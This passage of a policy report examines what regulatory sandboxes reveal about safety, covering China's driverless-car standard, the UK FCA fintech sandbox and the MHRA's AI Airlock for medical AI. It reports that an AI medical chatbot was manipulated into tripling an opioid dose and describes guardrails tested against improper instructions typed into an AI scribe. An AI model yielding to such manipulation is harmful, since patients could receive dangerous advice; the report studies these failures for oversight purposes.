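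The national standard followed the Wuhan outage but was not prompted by it. IGARR's *China* (2026), a consultancy's note dated five days before the outage, already described a draft that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. The consultation closed on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, so officials had time to take the outage into account. 王 reports that the version they completed in June bars driverless cars from depending on remote help and requires them to bring themselves to a safe stop if their connection fails. That addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan, but only a comparison with the March draft could show whether the outage changed the wording.

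The Chinese government published its safety standard for autonomous driving systems in the summer, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *告别单一里程竞赛 安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* (殷 and 龚, 2026), an article by two Chinese journalists, explains that a driverless system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. It adds that mileage will now serve only as supporting evidence, because it shows how much a system has been tested, not whether it is safe.

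Shanghai went further on emergencies with its rules of October 2026, which require a company to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide its author compiled with help from language models. Reaching one car in that time is much easier than reaching 100, so the rule's value in another mass outage would depend on how many crews a company keeps on duty.

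In August, Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in three outer districts, where the roads are simpler than the ring roads it had blocked. Another outage there would do less damage. But a lost connection could stop cars in a suburb as easily as in the centre, and a few months without an outage would prove little about a fault that first appeared after more than three years.

In November Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026). By mid-2026 the fleet had driven about 240 million kilometres without a driver, which is too short a distance to establish this from deaths alone. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause one or two deaths over that distance, with about a one in five chance of causing none. Crashes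 and injuries are common enough to support a comparison, but a crash record would barely reflect an evening when 100 cars blocked the roads and the police reported no injuries.

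## What have regulators learned from fintech sandboxes?

Financial regulators have used sandboxes mainly to learn how existing law applies to new products and, more recently, whether proposed rules are workable. There is much less public evidence that sandboxes have uncovered dangerous products. Most of that evidence comes from the UK, where the FCA has run its scheme since 2016.

### From application to exit

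Firms apply to the FCA's sandbox online. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff take two to three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment, and a panel of senior officials then takes 8 to 12 weeks to accept or reject it. An accepted firm has about four weeks to plan its test with a case officer. If the product needs a licence, the firm applies for restricted authorisation. The FCA can also waive particular rules or state in writing that it will not take enforcement action. Tests normally last around six months and involve a limited number of customers. Within three months of finishing, the firm sends the FCA an exit report, and it can then ask for a full licence.

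Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm must plan to serve the UK market, offer something genuinely new, benefit consumers, be ready to test and need the regulator's support. Previous testing and adequate safeguards count in its favour, while possible harm to consumers, markets or the financial system counts against it. The sandbox therefore favours products that the FCA already expects to be safe. But because firms must also need support, those with large compliance teams or businesses that easily fit the existing rules are less likely to get in.

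By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27%. The table uses figures that the FCA (2026) released after a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven rounds, 2016–2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the rounds ended, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| Year to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
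| Year to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some applications were still pending when the FCA compiled the figures. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance statistics, the low share in the latest year partly reflects demand, because applications almost tripled while the number of places barely changed. Of the applications the FCA declined, 59% did not show a need for support and 58% were not innovative enough (many failed on both counts). The FCA turned away about nine firms for each one it accepted, and it learned little about the rejected firms beyond what they wrote on their application forms.

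Some businesses could hardly take part. In the first year, several firms wanted to underwrite insurance, but many could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer. The FCA suggested they sell policies on behalf of an established insurer instead. That protected customers, but the FCA could not use the sandbox to see what happens when a new insurer runs short of money.

### Money, survival and patents

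In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues asked whether the sandbox helps firms raise money. They looked up participants in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. After excluding large companies and firms with missing data, they followed 56 firms quarterly from the start of 2014 to mid-2019.

The firms entered the sandbox in five rounds between November 2016 and April 2019, so the researchers could compare those already in it with those that would join later. For example, a firm that entered in 2018 could serve as a comparison in 2017 for one that entered in 2016. Comparing sandbox firms with ordinary start-ups would be misleading, because the FCA picks firms that look promising. It accepted both firms in the example, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the sandbox itself.

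After a firm entered the sandbox, its chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, an increase of about half relative to the 6.1% average. Cornelli and colleagues also report that the amount of capital raised went up by 15%, or about $700,000 on an average deal of $4.7 million. This second result is harder to interpret, so the first is safer to rely on. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount, which makes the percentage depend partly on the unit in which the money is counted.

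The researchers also matched 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and the funding results were almost the same. In early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the matched firms, a difference of about eight firms out of 54. A firm's chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter rose from 0.8% to 1.6% after entry. Across all 56 firms, that means about two more cases a year of a firm receiving a patent in a quarter.

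The survival result is weaker evidence than the funding result. A firm had to be operating when it entered the sandbox, whereas a comparison firm might already have closed by then. The FCA also favoured firms with enough resources to run a test. A better comparison would be with applicants the FCA narrowly rejected, but it does not publish their names.

Investors may have been reacting to the FCA's choice of firms rather than to anything the tests revealed. Cornelli and colleagues accept that selection could have served as a stamp of approval. They argue that the sandbox also reassured investors about unfamiliar firms, citing the fact that funding rose most from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a firm. But these investors are also the most likely to rely on a stamp of approval.

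The timing supports the same conclusion. Funding was already higher in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished, so the earliest investors had not seen the final results. Entry also brought legal advice and often a licence, so a stamp of approval probably explains only part of the increase in funding. Still, Deloitte (2018), which studied the sandbox with the industry body Innovate Finance, lists greater credibility in the market among firms' main reasons for applying. The FCA now advises firms not to apply if they are looking for an endorsement.

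Other studies also report economic benefits. Goo and Heo (2020) linked sandboxes to more venture capital for fintech firms, according to the law professor Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found some benefits for firms that did not take part.

These results don't show whether customers were better or worse off. A lender that hides its fees may attract more investment than an honest competitor and stay in business longer. Cornelli and colleagues said it was too early to judge the effect on consumers, and they did not try to measure what the FCA had learned. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that supporters of AI sandboxes still cite the funding result as evidence that the model works.

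The FCA's latest research has a similar focus. In November the FCA (2026) reported that about 71% of past participants were still active. It is now studying their commercial success and whether their original products still exist. Tracking the products could reveal more, because the FCA can ask why a surviving company dropped the product it tested.

### Who stays out, and who judges

Allen thinks regulators learn less from sandboxes than they expect. Her first reason is that joining is voluntary. A firm that has designed its product to comply fully with existing law does not need a sandbox, and a firm that claims the law does not apply to it has no reason to join. Regulators therefore learn nothing about either group, although the second may include some of the firms most likely to harm customers. Regulators then choose among the firms that do apply, often without clear criteria, so what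 they can learn is, in Allen's words, "skewed from the start".

The UK scheme fits this description only partly. The FCA publishes its criteria in detail, so its choices are less arbitrary than Allen suggests. Large, established companies such as HSBC and Lloyds have taken part, so the sandbox has included some firms that know how to comply. But the criteria add to the skew, because the FCA marks down firms whose business fits existing rules. No criteria can bring in a firm that never applies because it says the FCA has no authority over it, so a regulator has to investigate such firms to learn about them.

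Allen also argues that a sandbox can bias a regulator towards the firms it admits. Officials work closely with a firm for months, get most of their information from it and become partly responsible for its success. They may come to see the product as the firm does, especially if the technology is hard to understand. Allen calls this cognitive capture. A regulator that has become a "cheerleader" for a firm may judge it leniently and be slow to share bad news with regulators elsewhere who are supervising similar trials.

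This is an argument about incentives, and evidence that regulators actually treat sandbox firms more leniently would strengthen it. Researchers could check by comparing how often the FCA later takes action against former participants and against similar firms that did not take part. The FCA does review each firm's technology and cyber security before a test, so its officials should rely less on what the firm tells them. Allen's concern about information sharing holds even if officials are completely impartial. The FCA promises not to share a firm's proposal externally without consent unless the law compels it to.

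Allen also objects that sandboxes weaken rules that protect the public. That criticism is more persuasive against schemes that suspend rules than against the FCA's, which mostly grants restricted licences. But if a regulator doesn't need to relax rules to learn, it may not need a sandbox. Allen suggests that regulators could learn many of the same lessons at lower cost from an innovation hub, an office that advises firms on how the law applies to them.

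### Canada's crypto platforms and the case for advice

The most direct evidence on what regulators learn comes from Canada, where the law professor Doug Sarro studied how provincial securities regulators supervised cryptocurrency trading platforms in their sandboxes. A sandbox should let regulators spot new risks before a product reaches the public. According to Allen, Sarro found that the Canadian regulators tended to act only when a risk resembled one they already knew from traditional securities, or when customers had suffered harm serious enough to draw public attention to the regulators' apparent inaction.

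Sarro also found that the regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. Similarly, Wuhan's driverless taxis were still legally on trial after they had spread across the city. If a trial has no clear end, officials never have to decide whether it went well enough to allow wider use.

His study covers one industry in one country, and officials who fail to act on a risk may still know about it. But the Canadian regulators had the access sandboxes are supposed to provide, and it was apparently not enough to make them act early on unfamiliar risks.

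In a 2019 report, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance reviewed early sandboxes. According to Allen, they concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators they interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

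The FCA's experience partly supports this. Its Innovation Pathways service answers firms' questions about regulation without a live test, and by the end of 2023 it had supported 735 of 2,000 applicants, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. One firm, moneyGPS, wanted to bring a digital guidance tool from Australia to the UK and needed to know whether it required permission. An official can answer that by reading the law, but can't learn that way how often an algorithm recommends the wrong pension or what customers do when it does. The 2019 finding is therefore a good reason to stop using live tests for legal questions, but a much weaker reason to stop using them to look for failures.

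Cross-border tests have proved especially hard to arrange. In October 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. There has been no second round. Meeting several sets of strict criteria is much harder than meeting one. If two regulators each accepted 27% of applicants, independently of each other, only about 7% would satisfy both. With only two live tests, regulators had little chance of finding a fault that appears only when a product moves between legal systems.

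### Safeguards and withdrawals

In its assessment of the first year, the FCA was more favourable about what sandboxes can do for safety. It had worked with firms to design safeguards for individual tests. Several firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back, and in many of these tests the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value interest-free, so the FCA required it to hold extra capital to cover any such loans.

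These measures protected customers, but they mostly dealt with risks that officials had identified before the tests began, so they are not evidence that the tests taught safety lessons. For the house-sale guarantee, the main danger is a slump in which many homes fail to sell at once, and a six-month test in a normal market would be unlikely to include one. The firm did learn from its test that demand was higher than expected. This was useful to the firm, and the higher demand would make a slump more expensive.

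The digital currency tests came closer to producing safety lessons. The FCA observed that swings in currency values, uncertain transaction times and a shortage of exchanges limited how well the services worked. It warned that firms would have to manage these risks carefully at a larger scale. The FCA did not publish how many transfers went wrong or how much customers would have lost without the guarantee, so other firms could not tell which risk was most serious.

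More recent case studies also leave out any faults the tests found. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, a review of 2025, describes Count Finance's test of an app that gives fully automated financial advice. The test examined the algorithm's accuracy and reliability, and the FCA says it was able to explore the risks and safeguards, but it gives no error rate. The review also reports that investors later put about £2.7 million into Amplifi, a firm that uses AI to make financial documents clearer.

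The FCA describes one firm that withdrew in the first year because too few customers had signed up. It used the exit plan that every participant must have so that it can close its test safely. Nine other firms never started their tests, in some cases because they could not secure the partners they needed. About a third of the firms that tested in the first round significantly changed their business models before a wider launch. The FCA doesn't say whether any did so because they found a danger.

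There appears to be no public case of a UK firm abandoning a product because its sandbox test revealed harm to customers. The entry criteria may have kept out the worst products, or such cases may exist in exit reports that only the FCA has read. The tests may also have been too small to reveal harm. Money Dashboard, a budgeting app that went through the sandbox, has had more than 500,000 users, according to Cornelli and colleagues. If 500 customers had tried such an app without a problem, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in 500 users could still have one, or 3,000 of the 500,000.

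### Testing the stablecoin rules

In November 2025 the FCA began using the sandbox to test its own draft rules. It invited applications from firms that planned to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one pound. An issuer keeps assets in reserve to pay back anyone who returns a token. The FCA chose four of the 20 applicants: Monee Financial Technologies, ReStabilise, Revolut and VVTX. The firms' test plans had to follow the FCA's proposals on reserves and repayment, and the firms could test with real customers or with their own data.

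The FCA published its final rules in June 2026. One of them concerns issuers that want to keep part of their reserve in assets that may be harder to sell quickly, such as longer-term government bonds. The original proposal would have required these issuers to forecast their daily repayments over the next 14 days and add a margin based on their largest forecasting error in the previous 180 days. The total would have determined how much they had to keep in safer "core" assets, meaning short-term deposits and short-term government debt.

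Firms in the sandbox told the FCA that forecasts of this kind might be harder on smaller issuers. Others who responded to the consultation called the calculation complex and burdensome, and some pointed out that new issuers would have too little history to forecast accurately. The FCA's *Crypto Regime Stablecoin issuance* (2026) therefore dropped the forecast. An issuer must now hold in core assets the largest share of its reserve that it had to repay in one day during the past 180 days, or 5% if that is higher. It must keep a further 5% in deposits that it can withdraw on demand.

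If an issuer has a reserve of £100 million and repaid 8% of it on its busiest day, it needs £8 million in core assets and £5 million in on-demand deposits, and it can put the other £87 million into the wider range of assets. The FCA also changed the rules so that issuers must do the calculation on every day they make repayments, rather than every 14 such days as originally proposed.

This is the best-documented case of a fintech sandbox contributing to a rule. It answers one of Allen's criticisms, because the FCA published what the firms had told it, though without naming them individually. How much the sandbox contributed is less clear. The FCA mentions the four firms' comments alongside similar ones from the consultation, and a firm could have made the same point after trying the calculation on a spreadsheet. The firms had asked for a simpler rule and got one, which we would also expect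 if the regulator had grown too close to them. However, the FCA added the daily calculation to offset the risk of doing without forecasts, which is evidence against that explanation.

Nothing in the published rules suggests that the tests exposed a danger nobody had thought of. The main danger for a stablecoin is a run, in which many holders ask for their money at once. Suppose a new issuer with the same £100 million reserve has never repaid more than 2% in a day during its first few months. The formula would let it hold only £10 million in core assets and on-demand deposits. If a rumour led holders to return 20% of the tokens the next day, the issuer would owe £20 million and might have to sell £10 million of other assets quickly, because the rules normally require payment by the next business day.

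The FCA expects issuers to manage their reserves so that they can meet repayments, regardless of the minimum the formula sets. But a rule based on the past 180 days reflects only runs that have already happened, and four firms testing for a few months were unlikely to experience one. The FCA could have asked them to simulate a run, for example by having staff or volunteers return a fifth of the tokens without warning.

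## What failures have AI sandboxes found?

The best-documented failures come from the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened in 2024. They include a note-taking tool that added statements nobody had made, a monitoring system that missed a new disease, and hospital staff who may have begun to trust an AI too readily. Other AI sandboxes have reported a few similar faults, but much of their work has been about how the law applies to AI.

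Sandbox reports tend to list both product failures and legal uncertainties as findings. A health chatbot that invents a symptom has failed, but a chatbot may be working perfectly even if nobody can tell whether it legally counts as a medical device. Unclear law also matters for safety because it can leave a faulty product unsupervised, but clarifying the law doesn't show how often the chatbot is wrong.

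### Four products in the pilot

The Airlock's pilot ran from 2024 to March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), about 40 organisations applied during a two-week window. The regulator interviewed nine, chose five and finished with four, because one went into administration. Because time was short, it favoured applicants that had a product ready to test and, where needed, their own data. This is positive selection again, since a company that can't assemble test data is probably worse at finding its own faults.

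The MHRA used three settings. In a simulation, experts discussed invented scenarios at a workshop. In a virtual test, the company ran its product on stored or artificial data. The "real-world" setting was a shadow run in a hospital.

AutoMedica provided the clearest example of a company finding and fixing a fault. Its tool, SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions using official UK guidelines. An early version failed to answer 35 of 413 questions (8.5%), because its strict safety rules made it handle unfamiliar wording poorly. AutoMedica added information about drugs, and the next version failed to answer only 5 of 436 (1.1%). It could still list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needed a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

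AutoMedica gave these missing answers the lowest severity score, on the grounds that a doctor who receives no information can't act on wrong information. That score seems too low, since a hurried doctor might conclude that there was no relevant guideline.

The company was mainly interested in hallucinations, which are statements a language model makes up. Reviewers found them in 23 of 436 answers from ChatGPT-4o and in none of the 436 from SmartGuideline. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as 1 in 145. The MHRA warned that hallucinations may be too rare to appear in tests before a product goes on sale.

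Philips Healthcare was developing an AI tool to summarise radiology reports and found a weakness in a safeguard, a second AI model that judged the summaries. Two radiologists each checked the second model's verdicts on 70 summaries. They agreed with it about accuracy in 105 of 140 cases and about completeness in only 91. The second model also scored summaries higher if they included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery. Philips ran out of time to check the clinical accuracy of the summarising tool itself.

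OncoFlow, whose software prepares cancer cases for hospital meetings, found that its tool could struggle when documents disagreed, for example when a scan suggested that a cancer had spread but the laboratory report did not confirm it. For rare tumours with little guidance, the tool risked making confident but unsupported suggestions. The company made it flag uncertain cases for human review. The fourth participant, Newton's Tree, studied how hospital staff respond to AI, and its results are relevant to whether that kind of review works.

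### A note-taker that adds things

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA chose 7 of 51 applicants, but four of the seven took part only in workshops. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) says the other three carried out both virtual and real-world tests, but two of them contradict this in their own accounts. NHS England used only synthetic data, and Panakeia, which makes software for analysing tumour samples, did no testing in a working clinic or laboratory. Only TORTUS tested its product on live consultations.

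TORTUS makes an "AI scribe" that transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model to draft the clinical note from the transcript. The doctor can type extra information into a "context box" and must review the draft before adding it to the patient's record.

The company wanted to test two safeguards it had already built. The first, the Context Guardrail, checks what the doctor types and tries to block instructions that would take the tool beyond its purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The second, The Shell, compares the draft with the transcript and the typed information, then removes or rewrites anything they don't support.

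TORTUS also needed to measure how often a note went beyond the tool's stated purpose, which is to document consultations and not to make clinical decisions. As the company explains in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), it split each note into short chunks and looked for any that the consultation did not support. It then used another language model to check whether each unsupported chunk could change a diagnosis, change a prescription or affect a clinical decision in some other way. If this check flagged even one chunk, TORTUS counted the whole note as having "drifted".

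In one example, a note recorded that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the consultation supported this. A doctor who believed it might be slower to suspect asbestos-related lung disease. In another, the note recorded advice the doctor had never given, to seek help if symptoms got worse.

For the virtual test, TORTUS used practice consultations, many of them performed by doctors, students and actors, and added text to the context box for each one. Some of the text was ordinary, such as a remark about vitamins, and some was a direct request for the likely diagnosis and a recommended treatment. The company then produced each note four times, once for each combination of safeguards on and off.

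For the shadow run, it sent real consultations through the same four versions in the background while doctors kept using the normal product. The table gives the share of notes that drifted.

| Safeguards switched on | Virtual test | Shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail worked in the virtual test but had no statistically significant effect in the shadow run. TORTUS based that conclusion on the share of chunks in each note that drifted. By the simpler measure in the table, the guardrail seemed to help when The Shell was off, but when The Shell was on, slightly more notes drifted with the guardrail than without it.

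The 39% figure is for a version of the product that patients did not encounter, because TORTUS normally runs with both safeguards on. The 20% figure is closer to ordinary use, but it covers drafts that doctors had not yet corrected. TORTUS handled at least 53,681 real consultations in one week of the study. At a 20% rate, doctors would have had about 10,700 drafts to correct that week.

### Why the shadow run gave a different answer

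The virtual test showed whether the guardrail could stop misuse, but its effect in a clinic also depends on how often doctors try to misuse the tool, and they rarely do. If the guardrail blocks nine out of ten improper instructions, it prevents 900 bad notes in 1,000 when every note comes with such an instruction, but only about one when one note in 1,000 does. More virtual testing would not have shown TORTUS how often doctors try to misuse the tool, because the company chose how often the improper instructions appeared in the test.

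The shadow run is weak evidence that the guardrail is unnecessary. Doctors typed something into the context box in only about 15% of the real consultations, and TORTUS separately analysed only 87 of these cases. Even if none of the 87 had included an improper instruction, the true rate could have been as high as 3 in 87. TORTUS calls this kind of misuse unlikely but serious, which is a fair reason to keep the guardrail, though it shouldn't be credited with making everyday notes safer.

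The more worrying difference, in the bottom row of the table, is that with both safeguards on, real notes drifted twice as often as practice notes, even though the practice notes included deliberate attempts to cause trouble. By share of chunks, the gap was wider, at about 1.2% in real notes and 0.3% in practice notes. A company that had relied on the virtual test would have overestimated the value of one safeguard and underestimated the errors that remained.

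TORTUS suggests several reasons why real notes are harder. Real patients interrupt, mumble and bring their children, and microphones pick up background noise. Doctors also use hundreds of different templates. The practice consultations focused heavily on infections, while heart problems and mental health were among the most common subjects of the real ones. About 150 of the practice consultations existed only as text, so they could not reveal audio problems.

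A larger sample would not have helped much to find this failure. If one note in five has it, ten notes have about a 90% chance of including at least one that does. The failure was hard to notice because an invented sentence about asbestos looks exactly like a real one, so somebody had to compare each note with what people had actually said.

### What the drift figures leave out

The 20% figure may overstate the danger. A language model judged whether each invented statement mattered, and a statement counted if it might "plausibly" affect a decision. In the virtual test with both safeguards on, only 0.3% of notes had drift related to a diagnosis and 1% to a prescription. Nearly all the rest fell into the "other" category. Philips had already found that an AI judge can disagree with doctors quite often.

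TORTUS also had no comparison with notes that doctors write themselves. According to the MHRA, clinicians at a meeting of the Airlock's expert committee admitted that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. Tired doctors may also record advice they forgot to give, so the study can't show whether an AI scribe that drifts in 20% of notes is an improvement or much worse.

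In other ways the figure is too low. TORTUS compared each note with the transcript, so if the software transcribed a drug's name wrongly and the note repeated the mistake, the note would pass. The company also dropped its plan to study omissions, so a note that left out an allergy would pass if everything in it was true.

An average can also hide how many notes contain errors. With both safeguards on, an average of 98.9% of the chunks in a real note were supported by the consultation. If each note had 30 chunks and errors fell at random, about 28% of notes would still contain at least one unsupported chunk.

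The statements that TORTUS's scribe invented are a product failure regardless of their legal status, but the company also linked them to a legal question. It had certified the scribe as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category, which a manufacturer can do without an outside check. It concluded that drift could push the tool into "Class IIa functional territory", where an outside body would have to approve it. But the law classifies a device by its intended purpose, so unintended errors don't change its class. The introduction to the case study accordingly treats hallucinations as safety risks for the manufacturer to control, while features designed to guide a doctor's decisions may raise the device's class.

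Numan's part in the second phase was almost entirely about this kind of legal boundary. The company, which runs a weight-loss service with an AI health coach, wanted to know when the coach would become a medical device. Workshop participants were comfortable with the coach giving general advice on diet and exercise. They were less comfortable with it explaining a patient's own blood tests or remembering their health over time, and they doubted that a disclaimer would change whether it counted as a medical device. The discussion was useful to Numan, but it did not show how often the coach gives bad advice.

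### The disease that the monitors missed

NHS England tested a tool that summarises the notes from a patient's hospital stay, to find out whether automatic monitoring would detect changes in the tool's performance after release. The test used synthetic notes, and an AI judge scored the summaries for qualities such as completeness and readability.

The monitoring did detect some changes when NHS England replaced the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.6. The summaries became more complete and concise but harder to read. NHS England had not expected the loss of readability, and a hospital that assumed a newer model would be better in every way might have missed it.

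Then NHS England added an invented disease halfway through a four-week set of notes, to imitate an illness the model had never seen. The scores did not change. NHS England could trigger a warning only by deleting the symptoms and other details from the notes of patients with the disease, which left the summariser with little to summarise.

The MHRA's published case study gives two explanations. The summariser may have inferred what it needed from the surrounding symptoms, so its summaries were still good and there was nothing to detect. Or the judge, which had no more knowledge of the disease than the summariser, may have missed the same things. Doctors could have distinguished between the two by reading some of the summaries.

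Either way, the hospital would not have known that a new disease had arrived. NHS England concluded that it would be better to watch for unexpected terms in the notes and give staff a quick way to report problems. This finding meets the test for a safety lesson because it concerns a weak safeguard and came before the tool's wider release. The AI judge was also inconsistent. When NHS England ran the same notes through the system 500 times, the completeness scores varied so much that NHS England considered this way of measuring completeness probably inadequate.

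Panakeia's results were less surprising. Its software looks for a genetic feature of bowel cancer in images of tissue. In 791 patients from one Leeds hospital's archive, it correctly identified about 98% of the cancers that had the feature. It gave no definite answer in about a fifth of cases, and about three in ten of its positive results were wrong, partly because the feature is uncommon. These are ordinary measures of a diagnostic test, and because they came from a single hospital, they can't measure how well the software would work with another laboratory's scanners and stains, which workshop participants considered a major source of errors.

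### Will people keep checking?

Nearly every product in the Airlock depends on a person to catch its mistakes. One key insight in the second-phase report is that people may check an AI less carefully as they get used to it. The evidence for this in that phase was opinion. Workshop participants suspected that doctors would stop reading TORTUS's notes closely because the notes were accurate, but nobody measured whether doctors did.

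NHS England planned to test for over-reliance but dropped the idea because it was short of time and had no established users. A related project recorded how much doctors edited the summaries before accepting them, which revealed their dissatisfaction after one change to the model. It is unclear whether this measure could also detect growing carelessness, because doctors make fewer edits both when they stop paying attention and when the summaries improve.

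The only measurements come from the Newton's Tree pilot, which recruited four people at each of two hospitals, in Leeds and Glasgow, to read chest X-rays with suggestions from an AI. The Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and worked irregular hours, including nights. Three of the four Leeds readers were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and they worked in the daytime.

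This is consistent with tired or inexperienced people relying on the AI, but it doesn't prove that they do. The Glasgow readers may have learned, correctly, that the AI was usually right. The results were also interim, and one reader could have produced most of the trend. Researchers could test this better by slipping in some suggestions they knew to be wrong and counting how many the readers accepted.

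The MHRA's summary says the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital, but the case study behind it says only that the same data "may suggest a susceptibility" to over-reliance. An official who read just the first few pages would think the evidence was stronger than Newton's Tree had found.

### Differences between patients

There is even less evidence on whether these products work equally well for different groups of patients. DeepX Health makes software that assesses photographs of skin for signs of cancer. In its workshop, participants discussed what to do if the software performed worse on darker skin, which is scarce in British image collections. They debated whether images from other countries or artificial images could make up for the shortage, and how to avoid improving results for one group at the expense of another. DeepX did not measure in the Airlock how much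 the software's performance varied by skin tone, if at all.

The concern is reasonable because an overall score can easily hide a gap between patient groups. Suppose a tool detects 95% of cancers in most patients but only 75% in a group that makes up 5% of cases. Its overall detection rate would be 94%, so few people would check for a gap.

Errors are hard to detect when the right answer is unavailable. Eye2Gene's software predicts which gene causes a patient's inherited eye disease, but the genetic tests that could confirm its predictions are inconclusive for more than 40% of patients. If the software started making more mistakes on those patients, the company would have no reliable way to notice. TORTUS published no breakdown by patient group, although workshop participants mentioned accents as a possible source of errors.

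### Companies marking their own work

The companies ran all the virtual and real-world tests in the second phase and analysed the results themselves. The MHRA helped them choose what to investigate and advised on methods, but it did not look at their test data or technical files in the pilot. It said the Airlock was meant to explore problems with regulation, not to decide whether a product was safe.

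A company testing its own product has an interest in good results. AutoMedica decided how serious its own product's missing answers were, and TORTUS recommended that all AI scribes consider the kind of safeguard it had just shown to work. But TORTUS also reported that its other safeguard made no significant difference and that a fifth of its notes drifted, results that a company seeking only publicity would probably have left out.

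The greater difficulty is that nobody can check afterwards whether a doctor would agree with the AI judge. To protect patients' privacy, TORTUS designed its shadow run not to store the consultations, and even its own staff did not see them.

Two outside organisations evaluated the Airlock: the University of Nottingham in the pilot and the research agency Woodnewton in the second phase. Both studied how well the programme worked for those involved and found that participants valued it. Neither evaluation included an independent check of the products' error rates.

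Both phases were short. In the second, companies had about five months for testing and one for analysis, and the Airlock's technical experts said that 6 to 12 months of testing would be more appropriate. The extra time would matter most for failures that develop slowly. An invented history of asbestos exposure can appear in a scribe's notes on the first day, but doctors might take half a year to trust the scribe so much that they become careless.

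### AI sandboxes elsewhere

The FCA's AI Live Testing could produce stronger evidence than the Airlock because the firms in it deal with real customers who act on the results. It is too early to judge, since the evaluation is due in early 2027. Error rates would be the most useful thing for the evaluation to include, as the FCA's earlier sandbox reports mostly left them out.

Outside specialists did the testing in Singapore's 2025 assurance pilot, which exposed the chatbot with the Mandarin leak. The organisers later turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox. They advised other companies to examine the steps inside an AI product as well as its final answers, and to use AI judges with caution. In the Airlock, Philips and NHS England reached much the same view of AI judges.

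Sandboxes run by data-protection authorities have mostly answered legal questions. In Norway, the labour and welfare administration wanted to use a model to predict how long people would be on sick leave. The sandbox concluded that the agency could probably use such a model lawfully but might not have the right to train one on past cases. This conclusion did not cover how often the predictions would be wrong.

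A later Norwegian project came closer to a safety lesson. The university NTNU tried out Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which can search any file that an employee has permission to open. Many organisations are careless with these permissions. This does little harm while nobody knows where to look, but Copilot makes the files easy to find. The project advised other organisations to put their access controls in order before switching it on.

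The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped the identity-checking company Onfido study whether its face recognition was less accurate for some ethnic groups. Onfido had no data on people's ethnicity, so it used the country that issued their identity document as a rough substitute. DeepX or TORTUS would face the same problem if they tried to measure differences between patients without collecting sensitive data.

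Spain set up its pilot to prepare for the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it selected 12 high-risk AI systems, and the companies behind them practised meeting the law's requirements with help from officials and experts. The pilot's main public product was 16 compliance guides. A company can learn from this how to document its risks, but the documents will be unreliable if the testing behind them is poor.

Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI act on real patients. In January 2026 it allowed the health company Doctronic to use AI to renew routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can proceed without them. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, or higher if they don't check carefully. Doctronic had also told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but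 urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

Within months, an outside security company, Mindgard, reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of OxyContin, an opioid. Utah's trial excludes controlled drugs, so this doesn't mean that a patient there could have obtained the drug. But 250 renewals for honest patients would be unlikely to reveal that the chatbot could be manipulated, just as TORTUS's real consultations contained too little misuse to test its guardrail.

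| Scheme | Applicants and places | Who ran the tests | Real conditions? | Failure reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock pilot | About 40 applied, 5 chosen, 4 finished | The companies | Partly, with no effect on care | Missing answers, unreliable AI judge, possible over-reliance | AutoMedica improved its product; the MHRA recommended new guidance |
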